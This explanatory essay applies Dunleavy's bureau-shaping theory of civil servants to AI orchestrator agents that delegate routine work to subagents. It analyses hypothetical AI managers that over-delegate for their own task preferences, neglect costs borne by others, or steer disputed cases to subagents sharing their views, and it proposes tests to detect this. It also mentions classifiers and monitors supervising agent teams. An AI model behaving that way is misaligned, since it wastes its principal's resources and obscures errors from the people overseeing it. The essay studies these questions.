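# Bureau-shaping by AI managers: how orchestrator agents delegate routine work to subagents and contractors

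## What bureau-shaping is and what an orchestrator agent does

Bureau-shaping is a theory of how senior government officials behave. Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s. According to the theory, the people at the top of an agency care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budget. They would rather turn the agency into a small unit that gives advice and coordinates others, and they pass its routine work to other agencies and to contractors. AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions with tools as well as writing text. An orchestrator is an AI agent that manages others by dividing a job into parts, assigning them and combining the results. The agents it starts inside the same system are its subagents. Dunleavy's theory raises the question of whether an orchestrator, left to choose, would reshape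 its own job the way his officials reshape theirs.

Suppose an insurer puts an AI manager in charge of a claims office with a fixed monthly budget. The manager has to settle incoming claims, keep errors low and report to a human director. It may start subagents and hire contractors, meaning people, firms or separately operated AI agents that work for payment or under an agreement. Most of the work is routine: copying figures from repair invoices, checking that a policy was in force on the day of the accident and sending standard letters. A smaller part is coordination, such as deciding which claims need a closer look, judging the work that comes back and reporting each month to the director.

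The AI manager could do much of the routine work itself. If it delegates nearly all of that work and keeps the planning and reporting, that may simply be good management. It may also be an AI version of the bureau-shaping Dunleavy described, and the two look much alike to the director.

### Two theories of what senior officials want

Dunleavy was answering an older theory, budget-maximizing. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) listed what an official might want from the job, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage. He argued that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget, so officials seek the largest budget they can get, provided that it covers the cost of the bureau's output. The bureau can push for more than the public needs because it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of its whole output for a total budget, instead of selling each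 unit at a price. In Niskanen's worked example, consumers value the Qth unit of a service at 200 − Q, and the average unit costs 75 + 0.25Q. A competitive industry would stop at 100 units, where the two are equal. The bureau keeps expanding until total value equals total cost, 200Q − Q²/2 = 75Q + Q²/4, which gives about 167 units and a budget of 19,444, against the industry's 10,000. If such an official ran the claims office, they would check each claim more thoroughly than the insurer would choose to pay for, and would ask the director for the money to do it.

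Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, complained that models like this one left officials' wants vague, treated every agency as a hierarchy that delivers services itself, and put a single decision-maker at the top. He cites a count of more than 800 people in the top three ranks of Britain's civil service in 1980, spread over 47 departments. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, explain why a bigger budget does little for any one senior official. Most of the gains go to lower ranks, while senior officials bear most of the burden of fighting for the increase and have better ways to improve their own working lives.

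Senior officials instead want better jobs. According to Dunleavy's *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the fullest statement of the theory, they like to be close to policy and power, with wide discretion and a short hierarchy, and they dislike routine management. The work they mean to keep includes advising ministers, handling relations with Parliament, organizing legislation and "moving money around". The last item matters for the comparison with AI because these officials are willing to give up spending the money on services but keep control over where it goes.

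Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, list the ways Dunleavy's officials can reshape their bureaus. They can reorganize the agency internally, change its working practices, redefine its relations with outside partners or encourage competition with other bureaus. They can also get rid of "low-level troublesome work" by hiving it off (moving it to a subordinate agency) or contracting it out to firms. This shrinks the budget, which the theory predicts officials will accept.

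Shaw's *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* describes almost exactly this change at a real department that did similar work to the invented claims office. New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare paid the country's welfare benefits and had 5,980 staff in June 1997. Its senior managers had wanted for years to shed the operational work. When a new government took up employment reform, they successfully pressed for benefit payments to be merged with the state employment service. The payments arm moved to a new department in October 1998, taking nearly half the staff, and child protection left a year later. The remaining Ministry of Social Policy had fewer than 200 employees and spent almost all of its budget on its own policy work.

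The other department, the Department of Labour, ran the employment service and fought to keep it. Its leaders feared that their policy staff would get worse information once the people who dealt with job-seekers worked for somebody else. They lost, and 1,294 of the department's 2,196 staff moved out. Shaw found that the theory explained officials' behaviour well in the first department but poorly in the Department of Labour. Marsh and colleagues concluded that ministers did more than civil servants to bring about the comparable reforms in Britain. In his later summary, *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) allows for a kind of variation, in which different agency structures give top officials different motives and some of them do oversupply.

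### How an orchestrator works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To do anything else it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, permissions and limits. The harness greatly affects what an agent can do. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the software company LangChain on Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents. LangChain changed only the harness, and the share of tasks completed rose from 52.8% to 66.5%.

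A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Each document an agent reads and each result a tool returns takes up room there, and Zhu and colleagues describe how reasoning gets worse as old material piles up, even before the window is full. Companies measure and bill the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a manager reads everything itself, the reading costs money and fills the context window it needs for planning.

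Subagents are one way round this. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for delegation in the programming tool Claude Code, describes a sequence that would serve a claims office just as well:

1. The orchestrator receives a mandate from a human principal: a goal, some authority and some resources. In Claude Code the user's request sets the goal, while permission rules and usage limits set much of the rest.
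2. It picks a part of the job to delegate. Each kind of subagent comes with a short written description, and the model uses these to decide when to delegate and to which subagent.
3. It writes a task description. This is a handoff, the word for passing a task description down to a worker or a result back up.
4. The harness starts the subagent with a fresh context window. The subagent gets the task description, its own standing instructions and usually the project's general rules. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the files that the orchestrator has already read. (A "fork", which inherits the whole conversation, is the exception.)
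5. The subagent does the work with its own set of tools. It spends tokens of its own, and these count toward the same usage limits as the orchestrator's.
6. A summary goes back up, and the rest stays in the subagent's window. The harness marks the summary as a subagent's output, so that an instruction or a claim of approval inside it carries no authority from the user.
7. The orchestrator combines the results and reports to the principal.

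Suppose a manager receives a hundred claim files, each 5,000 tokens long. If it reads them all, it puts 500,000 tokens into its own context window. If subagents read them and send back 100-token summaries, the manager takes in only 10,000 tokens, though the subagents still process 500,000. But the manager then knows only what is in the summaries, so if a subagent misses a forged invoice, the manager can't tell from the summary. New Zealand's labour officials had much the same worry about losing the employment service.

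A subagent in Claude Code can start subagents of its own, by default to three layers below the main agent. At the third layer the harness withholds the delegation tool, so an agent there has to do the work itself. By default an agent cannot start another subagent while 20 are running, though Anthropic sets no cap on the total over a session. The orchestrator and every subagent and contractor below it make up a delegation tree. Unlike subagents, contractors work outside the orchestrator's system. If the AI manager hires a firm of loss adjusters, the manager's harness does not set the firm's tools or permissions, and the manager learns about the work from whatever the firm sends back.

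### The conjecture

The conjecture is that orchestrators, given discretion, will delegate more routine work and keep more coordination work than cost and quality justify. Routine work means execution that follows from earlier decisions, such as searching, testing, data entry or standard coding. Coordination work means planning, assigning, judging, combining results and reporting to the principal.

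The phrase "given discretion" excludes many cases. If the director has told the AI manager to leave data entry to subagents, or the harness gives it no tool for entering data, we can't infer from the delegation what it would do when free to choose.

Anthropic recommends subagents for self-contained work that produces a lot of output the main agent will not need again. It also lists other sound reasons to delegate, such as restricting what a subagent can access or sending simple tasks to a cheaper model. An orchestrator that follows this advice will delegate a great deal of routine work and keep a great deal of coordination, so this pattern alone does not confirm the conjecture. Evidence of bureau-shaping would be more delegation than its benefits justify. Finding it requires weighing the money, time and context-window space saved against the tokens used for the task description, the tokens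 the subagent uses to gather background, the checking afterwards, and the mistakes caused by missing context.

In the claims office, suppose the manager could enter thirty simple claims itself for 20 cents' worth of tokens. Delegating them would cost 35 cents, including the handoff and the check, with the same number of errors and no shortage of time or space. Delegating one such batch is a misjudgment. A manager that is bad at estimating costs will err in both directions, sometimes keeping data entry it should have delegated and sometimes delegating planning it should have kept. The conjecture predicts that the manager will instead delegate the thirty claims month after month and keep planning that a subagent could do better for less. If this pattern is stable and cost and quality do not explain it, the manager has a task preference in the sense used here. The term describes behaviour and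 does not imply that the manager enjoys anything. The preference could come from a line in its instructions or from its training.

Niskanen's theory predicts instead that the manager of the same office will press for more money and more tokens, whatever mix of work it ends up with. The two predictions may be hard to tell apart in practice. When New Zealand's welfare department stopped paying benefits, the cost of those benefits left its budget too. But when an orchestrator hands data entry to its subagents, their tokens still count toward the same limits as its own, and total usage may well grow. A manager could therefore look like a budget-maximizer when it has only delegated too much. The same problem arises with contracting out if the contractor's fee comes from the same monthly budget.

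A more basic reason for caution is that Dunleavy built his theory for people with careers and tastes. As he described them in 1991, models of this kind assume that people have well-formed preferences, rank them consistently, and act for their own welfare or that of their immediate family. An AI manager has no family or salary, and no one knows how to verify whether routine work bores it. Whether it has anything that functions like a taste for interesting work is an open question. Dunleavy thought that models of self-interest could never explain all social behaviour even among humans, and recommended them as a way to see how far a simple assumption will go. Applying such a model to software stretches that assumption much further.

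No published study appears to test the theory directly on AI agents, so the conjecture that it applies to them rests on indirect evidence from experiments on how agents delegate and from the design of systems already in use. Some developers report the opposite of what the conjecture predicts, with orchestrators delegating too little. Zhu and colleagues write that people who build multi-agent systems often run into "pseudo-orchestration", in which the agent designated as orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never properly divides the work. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a user forum and they count no cases.

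## The bureau-shaping argument step by step, and whether it carries over to AI

Dunleavy's prediction rests on three claims about senior officials: budget growth takes effort and brings them little, they care a great deal about the kind of work they do, and they have enough discretion to reorganize their agencies. If all three hold, officials have good reason to reorganize in ways that improve their own jobs. Any of these claims may fail for AI managers, even if it holds for civil servants.

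### Dunleavy's argument

Dunleavy's argument starts by dividing an agency's budget into four layers, as Alter-Shaw (2001) explains in *Shaping the Bureau or Maximising the Budget?*, a doctoral thesis on the same New Zealand reforms as Shaw's article. The core budget pays for the agency's own running costs, mostly salaries. The bureau budget adds payments to firms and individuals, including welfare benefits. The programme budget adds money the agency passes to other public bodies. The super-programme budget adds what other bodies spend from their own funds on work the agency plans or can take credit for. In the claims office, tokens for the AI manager and its subagents would belong to the core budget, and settlements to policyholders to the bureau budget.

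Officials of different ranks gain from different layers of the budget. Junior and middle-ranking officials want the core budget to grow because it creates posts for them to rise into. Senior officials gain some status and patronage from a larger bureau budget, but they also get more contracts to negotiate and monitor and more payments to administer by fixed rules, which can easily make their jobs worse.

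Dunleavy accepts that officials want a good income, but argues that past a certain level, extra pay matters less to them and the work itself matters more. He says that they like discretion, closeness to power, innovative work with long time horizons, and small units of able colleagues, and that they dislike open conflict and postings far from the capital.

An individual can get better work by winning promotion or moving to another agency. Once those options run out, senior officials have a reason to act together to change their own agency. They most want to be rid of the routine work, and they are best placed to shed it because they have more influence over the agency's decisions than anyone below them.

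The table lists Dunleavy's five ways of reshaping a bureau. The last column gives the nearest equivalent of each for an orchestrator. These equivalents are inferences and not part of his theory.

| Strategy | What senior officials do | Nearest equivalent for an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reorganization | Put routine work into separate units that need little attention from the top | Set up standing subagents for data entry and letters |
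| New working practices | Move resources from routine work into policy analysis and management systems | Spend more of its own tokens on planning and review |
| New relations with outside partners | Change the terms with suppliers and client groups, and depend on them less | Ask contractors for finished results instead of supervising each step |
| Competition with other bureaus | Win attractive policy tasks from other agencies | Take over planning that another agent does |
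| Load-shedding, hiving off and contracting out | Move routine functions to other agencies or to firms | Hire a contractor to run data entry |

Dunleavy considered the last of these by far the most radical. Starting a subagent is less radical, because the subagent is more like a separate unit within the department. An office that adds subagents also grows, whereas Dunleavy's officials want a small policy unit.

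### How the argument fared with human officials

The best-known test is Britain's Next Steps reform. From 1988, the government moved the delivery of many services into semi-autonomous agencies, each with its own budget, performance targets and chief executive. James (2001), in *The 'Next Steps' agency model in UK central government 1988-1998*, counts 155 new agencies in that decade, although 14% of them were largely existing bodies under new names. In departments that set up agencies, 70% of senior officials ended up in the parent department, which kept most of the policy work. Dunleavy would expect this pattern, but it does not show that officials' preferences caused it.

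Marsh and colleagues doubted that senior officials share a preference for policy work. Of the 77 serving and retired senior officials they interviewed, some preferred policy work, others preferred management and others liked a mixture. One permanent secretary, the top official in a department, welcomed a drop in his time on policy from about half to less than 30%. More than 80% of the interviewees thought that the management role of permanent secretaries had grown since the reforms, and none thought that their policy role had. This suggests that any attempt by officials to escape management by reshaping their departments had failed.

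Dowding and James defended the theory in *Analysing Bureau-Shaping Models* (2004). Their critics Marsh, Richards and Smith restate the main points in a rejoinder, *Understanding and Explaining Civil Service Reform* (2004). Dowding and James regard interviews as soft evidence, since people may lie, remember selectively or tell interviewers what they think the interviewers should know. They think actions are a better guide to preferences. They also argue that officials would have ended up with even more management without the reforms.

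The rejoinder answers that people often do things they do not want to do, and that no evidence could refute a claim about what would have happened otherwise. It also points out that the government had cut core budgets by the mid-1990s, although the theory predicts that officials will protect them. The complaint that the claim is untestable seems too strong, because researchers could compare departments that set up agencies early with departments that delayed, though the two groups would differ in other ways too.

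James (2003), who defends the theory, had already given both ministers and senior officials a part in the reform in *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall*. In the concluding chapter, *The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies*, James argues that ministers were unhappy with how little attention officials paid to management, but had no plan for agencies. Senior officials could have responded by managing more themselves. Instead, they chose a reform that let other people do the managing, partly out of interest in their own work and partly because they thought it was the best way to make policy. This account fits more of the evidence than one in which either group acted alone. Its weakness, which Cline (2004) points out in a review of the book, is that James interviewed senior officials but no politicians, although the account depends on both.

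Marsh and colleagues count the growth in management as evidence against Dunleavy, who argues that officials prefer policy advice. But an AI orchestrator's coordination work includes assigning tasks and judging results, which is management. One permanent secretary told Marsh and colleagues that a large part of the job was now getting the new agencies to work together. Delegation creates coordination work, so an orchestrator could end up doing little else without preferring it.

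In New Zealand, the theory fitted the welfare department but not the Department of Labour. By 1992 the welfare department had put each of its services into a separate business unit, which made them easy to detach later. It then advised ministers to extend a new work scheme from the long-term unemployed to all beneficiaries of working age. The extension raised the number of people covered from 82,672 to 354,234 and, as Shaw explains, strengthened the case for merging benefit payments with the employment service.

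The Department of Labour argued against the wider scheme as well as the merger. Its finances also did not fit the theory, which predicts that an agency's own running costs will become a larger part of its spending when it turns into a policy unit. The department's running costs fell from a third of the programme budget to just under a quarter.

Both departments wanted the merged service to be an autonomous public body, but the Cabinet made it a government department. In 2001 a new government recombined policy and delivery, apparently without asking officials. Shaw also warns that officials may shed work to improve efficiency, or because another provider has more expertise. This can look like bureau-shaping even when nobody involved wanted a more interesting job.

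### Delegating to people who agree

Officials may also delegate to protect their policies. The political appointees who run American federal agencies usually leave when the presidency changes hands, while career civil servants stay and have strong protection against dismissal. Appointees regularly give these civil servants the power to make final decisions. In *Strategic subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou (2023) count nearly 1,600 recorded transfers of consequential powers over 40 years. At the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, the commissioner passed the power to approve new drugs to career officials in 33 positions.

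Feinstein and Nou estimated the political views of appointees and civil servants from their campaign donations and compared them with delegations published from 1979 to 2019. Appointees delegated more when the civil servants' views were close to their own, especially in the last months before the other party took over. Court doctrine and interest groups can make these delegations hard to reverse, so a departing appointee can protect a policy by leaving the decisions to civil servants who support it.

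Dunleavy's bureau-shaping officials delegate routine work and keep the decisions, whereas these appointees delegate decisions to people they trust to make them well. An AI manager with the appointees' motive might send disputed claims to a subagent that shares its lenient reading of the policy terms, even when the claims are interesting. The insurer could test for this by replacing that subagent with a stricter one that has the same cost and error rate. A manager that delegates to protect its own views should then keep more of the disputed claims, while one that delegates because it dislikes the task should go on delegating.

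### A small model of the decision

The model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. It covers a single choice, in which an orchestrator either does a task itself or gives it to a worker. Six quantities matter:

- *a* is the cost of doing the task itself, including the time and context-window space it takes up.
- *h* is the cost to the orchestrator of the handoff and of checking the result.
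- *w* is the worker's cost.
- *e* is the expected cost of the extra errors that delegation causes.
- *t* is the orchestrator's distaste for the task, in the same units as the costs. It is negative for a task the orchestrator favours.
- *k* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the orchestrator gives to costs borne by others.

The orchestrator delegates when

*a* + *t* > *h* + *k*(*w* + *e*).

The principal bears all the real costs and has no stake in the orchestrator's tastes, so delegation is worthwhile for the principal only when *a* is greater than *h* + *w* + *e*. An orchestrator with *t* = 0 and *k* = 1 makes the same choice the principal would.

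Suppose the AI manager has a batch of routine date checks, and the units are cents. If the manager does the batch itself, the insurer pays 10. If it delegates, the insurer pays 12: 3 for the handoff and checking, 6 for the worker, and an average of 3 for extra errors, equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 mistake. The manager should therefore keep the batch. The last row of the table is a planning task with *a* = 8, *h* = 1, *w* = 3 and *e* = 2.

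| Task | *t* | *k* | Keeping (*a* + *t*) | Delegating (*h* + *k*(*w* + *e*)) | What the manager does | What is cheaper for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date checks | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 | Keeps | Keeping |
| Date checks | 3 | 1 | 13 | 12 | Delegates | Keeping |
| Date checks | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | Delegates | Keeping |
| Planning | −3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Keeps | Delegating |

If the manager has no distaste for the date checks and gives full weight to the costs that fall on others, it keeps them. It delegates them if its distaste is 3, or if it has no distaste but counts only half of those costs. In the planning task, the manager makes the opposite mistake. It keeps the plan because it favours planning, even though passing it to a worker would cost the insurer 6 cents instead of 8.

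Each mistake costs the insurer 2 cents, or $20 over a thousand tasks. A director looking at a single task would hardly notice.

For the date checks, the manager delegates if its distaste *t* is above 2 when *k* is 1, or if *k* is below about 0.78 when *t* is 0. It keeps the batch with *t* = 1 alone (11 for keeping against 12 for delegating) and with *k* = 0.8 alone (10 against 10.2), but delegates with both (11 against 10.2). A manager could therefore over-delegate when neither its preference nor its neglect of other people's costs would be enough separately.

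Writing instructions and checking results are coordination work, so a manager that favours coordination may not count *h* as a full cost. The model leaves this out. If the manager counted *h* as zero instead of 3 cents, delegating the date checks would seem to cost only 9 cents, and it would delegate them even if it had no distaste for them.

### Telling distaste from ignored costs

Only *t* represents bureau-shaping. A manager with *t* = 0 and *k* = 0.5 has no preference about the kind of work it does, but it undercounts the burden on others. James found something similar in Britain's Benefits Agency, which paid out welfare benefits. The agency concentrated on its own targets, and other public bodies ended up using its inaccurate information. This could happen even if nobody at the agency disliked careful record-keeping, because the targets left out the harm to everyone else.

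In the example, both managers delegate the date checks, and a record of who did the work would look the same. Changing the conditions separates them:

- **Charge the manager for everything.** If the worker's cost and the cost of errors count fully in the manager's own performance measure, and the manager responds to that measure, *k* rises to 1. The manager that ignored costs now keeps the date checks (10 against 12). The one with a distaste for them still delegates (13 against 12).
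- **Raise the worker's price.** Suppose the worker now costs 8 cents instead of 6. The manager with a distaste of 3 stops delegating (13 against 14). The manager that counts half of other people's costs carries on (10 against 8.5).
- **Offer it a planning task.** With *t* = 0 and *k* = 0.5, the manager delegates the planning in the example (8 against 3.5). A bureau-shaping manager keeps it.

The planning task is probably the most useful of these tests because a manager that ignores the costs of delegating will delegate everything too readily, including planning. Ignoring costs therefore can't explain why a manager gives away routine work but holds on to planning work it should delegate. A task preference is an obvious candidate.

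Honest miscalculation can look like either one. If the manager believes that the extra errors cost 0.5 cents when they cost 3, delegating the date checks appears to cost 9.5 cents, so it delegates. The director can test for this by giving the manager the true error figures. A manager that was only mistaken should then change its behaviour.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If the manager ignores costs, the insurer can change which costs it counts. This requires accounts that cover the whole delegation tree. If the manager prefers certain tasks, better accounts will reveal the waste but may not stop it, and the insurer may have to change the instructions or the model.

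### Whether the assumptions hold for an AI manager

No experiments have directly tested how well Dunleavy's assumptions fit an orchestrator, so any judgment about the fit is an inference from how such systems work.

Dunleavy's claim about budgets probably carries over least well. Officials do not fight for a larger budget, partly because they must share the gains with many colleagues, while the effort falls on those who do the fighting. An orchestrator has no such colleagues. It is the lone decision-maker at the top that Dunleavy criticized older theories for assuming. If more tokens help it, it gets the full benefit, and asking for them may take one message to the director. A larger budget would help it carry out its mandate by letting it check more claims and retry failed work. Niskanen's theory may therefore describe an orchestrator's approach to budgets better than Dunleavy's.

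The two motives can also coexist. In James's version of the theory, senior officials want as much policy work as possible and a large budget for the routine work that others do. An AI manager could likewise delegate data entry and then ask for more money to pay for it. Rising spending would not rule out bureau-shaping, so the theory is harder to refute with budget figures alone.

Tastes are less of an obstacle than they appear, because the model needs only a number, *t*, that consistently shifts the manager's choices. But *t* is easy to abuse. Marsh and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen's warning that a person's interests can be defined so that every choice appears to serve them. Similarly, someone who observes too much delegation can always invent a *t* large enough to explain it. That explanation is testable only if researchers estimate *t* from one set of tasks and use it to predict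 the manager's choices on another.

This is much easier to do with AI than with civil servants. The argument over Next Steps stalled partly because each side distrusted the other's evidence, and nobody could repeat the reforms under different ministers. Researchers can give an orchestrator the same claims hundreds of times and change only the worker's price. The model's own statements about what it prefers would be weak evidence, for much the same reasons that Dowding and James gave for doubting interviews.

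An orchestrator's behaviour could also mislead researchers. James points out that people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, end up with a result neither wanted. Several orchestrators sharing one token allowance might delegate heavily for a similar reason, each using up tokens before the others can. Researchers should therefore test an orchestrator both alone and alongside others.

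Persistence over time is harder to judge. New Zealand's welfare department had its separate units by 1992 but became a policy ministry only in 1999, so its officials waited years for the better job. Many orchestrators exist for only one task, and a new session may begin with no memory of the previous one. Such an agent has little reason to try to improve its future working conditions. But a preference can outlast the session if it comes from the model's training or standing instructions. Agents in every claims office with the same model and instructions would then tend to make the same choices month after month, without any of them planning it. The structure can also persist. If one session sets up a standing subagent for data entry, the next may use it.

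That would be closer to a habit than to the strategy Dunleavy described. It could also affect more offices than any one official's tastes, since a single model may run thousands of them. It could disappear when the developer replaces the model.

Discretion varies most between systems. The New Zealand officials needed ministers to give them the opportunity, and ministers later took it away. An orchestrator doesn't need a coalition agreement or colleagues' consent to start a subagent. But a harness can enforce a limit more strictly than most governments can, because an agent without a delegation tool cannot start a subagent.

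Whether the argument carries over also depends on what the manager's discretion covers. Choosing who will handle the next batch of claims is a much smaller power than redesigning the claims office, and Dunleavy's theory is about redesign. If the developers have already defined a planning role for the manager and a set of subagents for the routine work, and the manager can only choose among those subagents, then the developers shaped its job, though it may still delegate too much.

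## How system design assigns coordination to the orchestrator

Many orchestrators do nothing but manage because their designers either gave them no tools for other work or prompted them to delegate. Only agents that choose their own structure can show bureau-shaping, and few experiments give agents that choice.

### An orchestrator with two actions

A typical orchestrator can act directly, for instance by running a command or editing a file. It can also delegate a task or submit a final answer. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe a system that removes the first option. They write the orchestrator's possible actions as

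{Delegate(*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*), Finish(*y*)}

where *y* is the final answer and the other letters are the four fields of a handoff. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented claims office.

| Field | What the orchestrator passes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (*I*) | The goal of the subtask and what counts as success | Find out whether the policy was in force on the day of the accident, and cite the clause |
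| Context (*C*) | The parts of the earlier work that matter for this subtask | The policy number, the date and a note that the customer has two policies |
| Tools (*T*) | The only tools the subagent may use | Read access to policy records, but no access to payments |
| Model (*M*) | The language model that runs the subagent | A cheap model for a date check, a stronger one for a suspected forgery |

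The subagent sends back a short summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed. The orchestrator then delegates again or submits its answer. It can reason about the results and answer an easy question without delegating, but it can't open a file or run a search. In the experiments, the orchestrator had up to ten attempts at each task, and each subagent had up to 50 steps.

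Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with four other agent systems, using Google's Gemini-3-Flash as the model throughout. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files, AOrchestra got 80.0% right on the first try, against 66.1% for the best rival. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 52.9% against 34.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents must fix real bugs in open-source software, it scored 82.0% against 64.0%.

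AOrchestra did not always lead. When its subagents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, it fixed 76% of the bugs, while a simple coding agent using DeepSeek alone fixed 84%. AOrchestra also cost more, averaging 79 cents per GAIA question with Gemini-3-Flash, against 7 cents for a basic single agent that got 49.1% right. Teams often cost more than single agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found that they cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much in a test of building software.

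Choosing which context to give each subagent seems to be valuable work. On 50 GAIA questions, AOrchestra scored 96% when the orchestrator made that choice, 86% when subagents got only the instruction, and 84% when they got all of the orchestrator's context. The gap between 96% and 86% is only five questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

None of these results shows that an orchestrator works better without tools of its own. The rival systems differ from AOrchestra in many ways at once, and the more controlled comparisons change the context, the models or the type of subagent rather than the orchestrator's tools. AOrchestra might do just as well for less money if it could also run quick searches itself.

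The design also rules out most of what the conjecture predicts. The orchestrator cannot do the routine work itself, so it never chooses between doing a task and delegating it. Subagents run every command and search, whatever the orchestrator might have preferred.

Researchers could still test the other half of the conjecture, that an orchestrator keeps too much coordination work. Nothing in the list of actions stops AOrchestra's orchestrator from asking a subagent to draft a plan or judge another agent's result, so a test could check whether it does so when a subagent would plan better at lower cost.

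Even within a fixed structure, developers can change how an orchestrator manages, including how much it spends on subagents, through the examples and instructions they give it. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 2,000 examples of Gemini-3-Flash orchestrating. Its GAIA score rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, while the average cost per question rose from 36 to 68 cents. The trained model made 56% more attempts. In another test, they kept the orchestrator's model unchanged and had a second model rewrite its instructions, using feedback on success and cost. The score rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, and the cost fell from 70 to 57 cents.

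### Prompts that appoint a manager

Telling an orchestrator to delegate constrains it less than withholding the tools to do the work itself. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), an experiment on managers' authority to send work back, uses an older way of describing organizations of agents, in which one part lists the roles and the links between them and another states what each role is obliged or permitted to do. An agent told to delegate has an obligation, but it can ignore that obligation if it also has the tools to do the work.

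The largest example is a team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked the agents to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. All the agents ran an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. One was the lead and the other 999 were helpers.

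The team had to prove the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Each of these 60 statements came with a one-line description. The agents also got the definitions they needed, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. Each agent had its own isolated computer with a command line, a file editor and Lean. They shared a code repository, where a grader checked submitted proofs, and a database for claiming tasks, exchanging notes and logging finished work. The agents finished in 28.7 hours.

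Martin and colleagues told the lead to divide up the problem and give the parts to helpers. They told the helpers to expect assignments from the lead and to ask it about anything they did not understand. During the run, the lead also received 19 automatic messages that gave the time left and urged it to carry on. The team got no other guidance on how to prove the theorem or organize itself. That left the lead to decide how finely to divide the statements, how many helpers to put on each part and whether to appoint deputies. It could also have worked on proofs itself, since it had the same tools as the helpers.

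With 999 helpers and only 60 statements, or about 17 helpers per statement, much of the work must have been in breaking the statements into smaller pieces. The agents used the database to claim tasks, so helpers probably picked up at least some of these pieces from a common list instead of having the lead assign them all. If so, the actual division of labor was looser than the instructions suggest.

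If the lead wrote no proofs, that wouldn't show that it prefers managing, because it may have been following its instructions to assign the work. But if it wrote many despite those instructions, that would count against the conjecture.

An earlier proof had used a different arrangement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. As Martin and colleagues explain, a researcher directed dozens of agents, which worked through a platform called Prove2Me. The platform kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could use the graph to find pieces that were ready to work on. The November prompt instead gave the job of splitting up the problem to the lead.

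The later team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison doesn't show that the hierarchy caused these reductions, because the later team also had a newer model and a head start from the earlier proof.

The November run had strong safeguards. The agents had no internet access, and all outside connections went through a single gateway. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. These controls limited what the agents could do but did not specify how they divided the work.

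Smaller users write similar rules. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), Oskar Groth, the only person at the software company Cindori, describes a written workflow for his coding agents. Each project has one orchestrator, which starts a separate agent for each piece of work, follows up on progress and brings questions back to Groth. The workflow specifies that the orchestrator itself "doesn't build".

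The system later grew another layer. Each product or area, such as customer support, now has its own orchestrator. Above them, an orchestrator of orchestrators passes new work to the right area, follows up on anything that has stalled and sends Groth a daily digest. It does none of the work in those areas. Groth designed this structure, although viewed alone it could look like the work of a perfect bureau-shaper, with a small coordinating office and all the operational work in other hands.

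Cindori's app Backdrop had 363 commits, or saved sets of code changes, from January to early September 2026, and 2,028 in the two weeks from the end of September. Commit counts are a poor measure of useful work, though, and before then Groth had often worked for a day or more without making one. The biggest jump also came after he moved the same orchestrator setup from OpenAI's Codex to Claude Opus 5.5, and he says that the model made the difference.

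Some products build in this division of labour. Claude Code's agent teams feature, which is experimental and off by default, has a lead session that, according to Anthropic, coordinates work, assigns tasks and combines the results.

### Whether the appointment matters

If agents would organize themselves in much the same way without being told, a prompt that appoints a manager might not distort the evidence very much. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on this. Teams of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic varied the model and the team size, and tried three prompts:

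- The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
- The role prompt also told them what kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- The "CEO hierarchy" prompt made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that the teams merged. It also measured code sharing, or how much each agent worked on files that others had mostly written. An agent that works only on its own files scores zero. Suppose instead that an agent wrote 80 lines of one 100-line file and 20 lines of another, so other agents wrote 20% of the first and 80% of the second. Weighting each percentage by the agent's own share of the file gives a score of (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32.

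The prompts made little difference. In all three versions, the games ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. The choice of model mattered much more. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. Teams using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only teams using Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared work.

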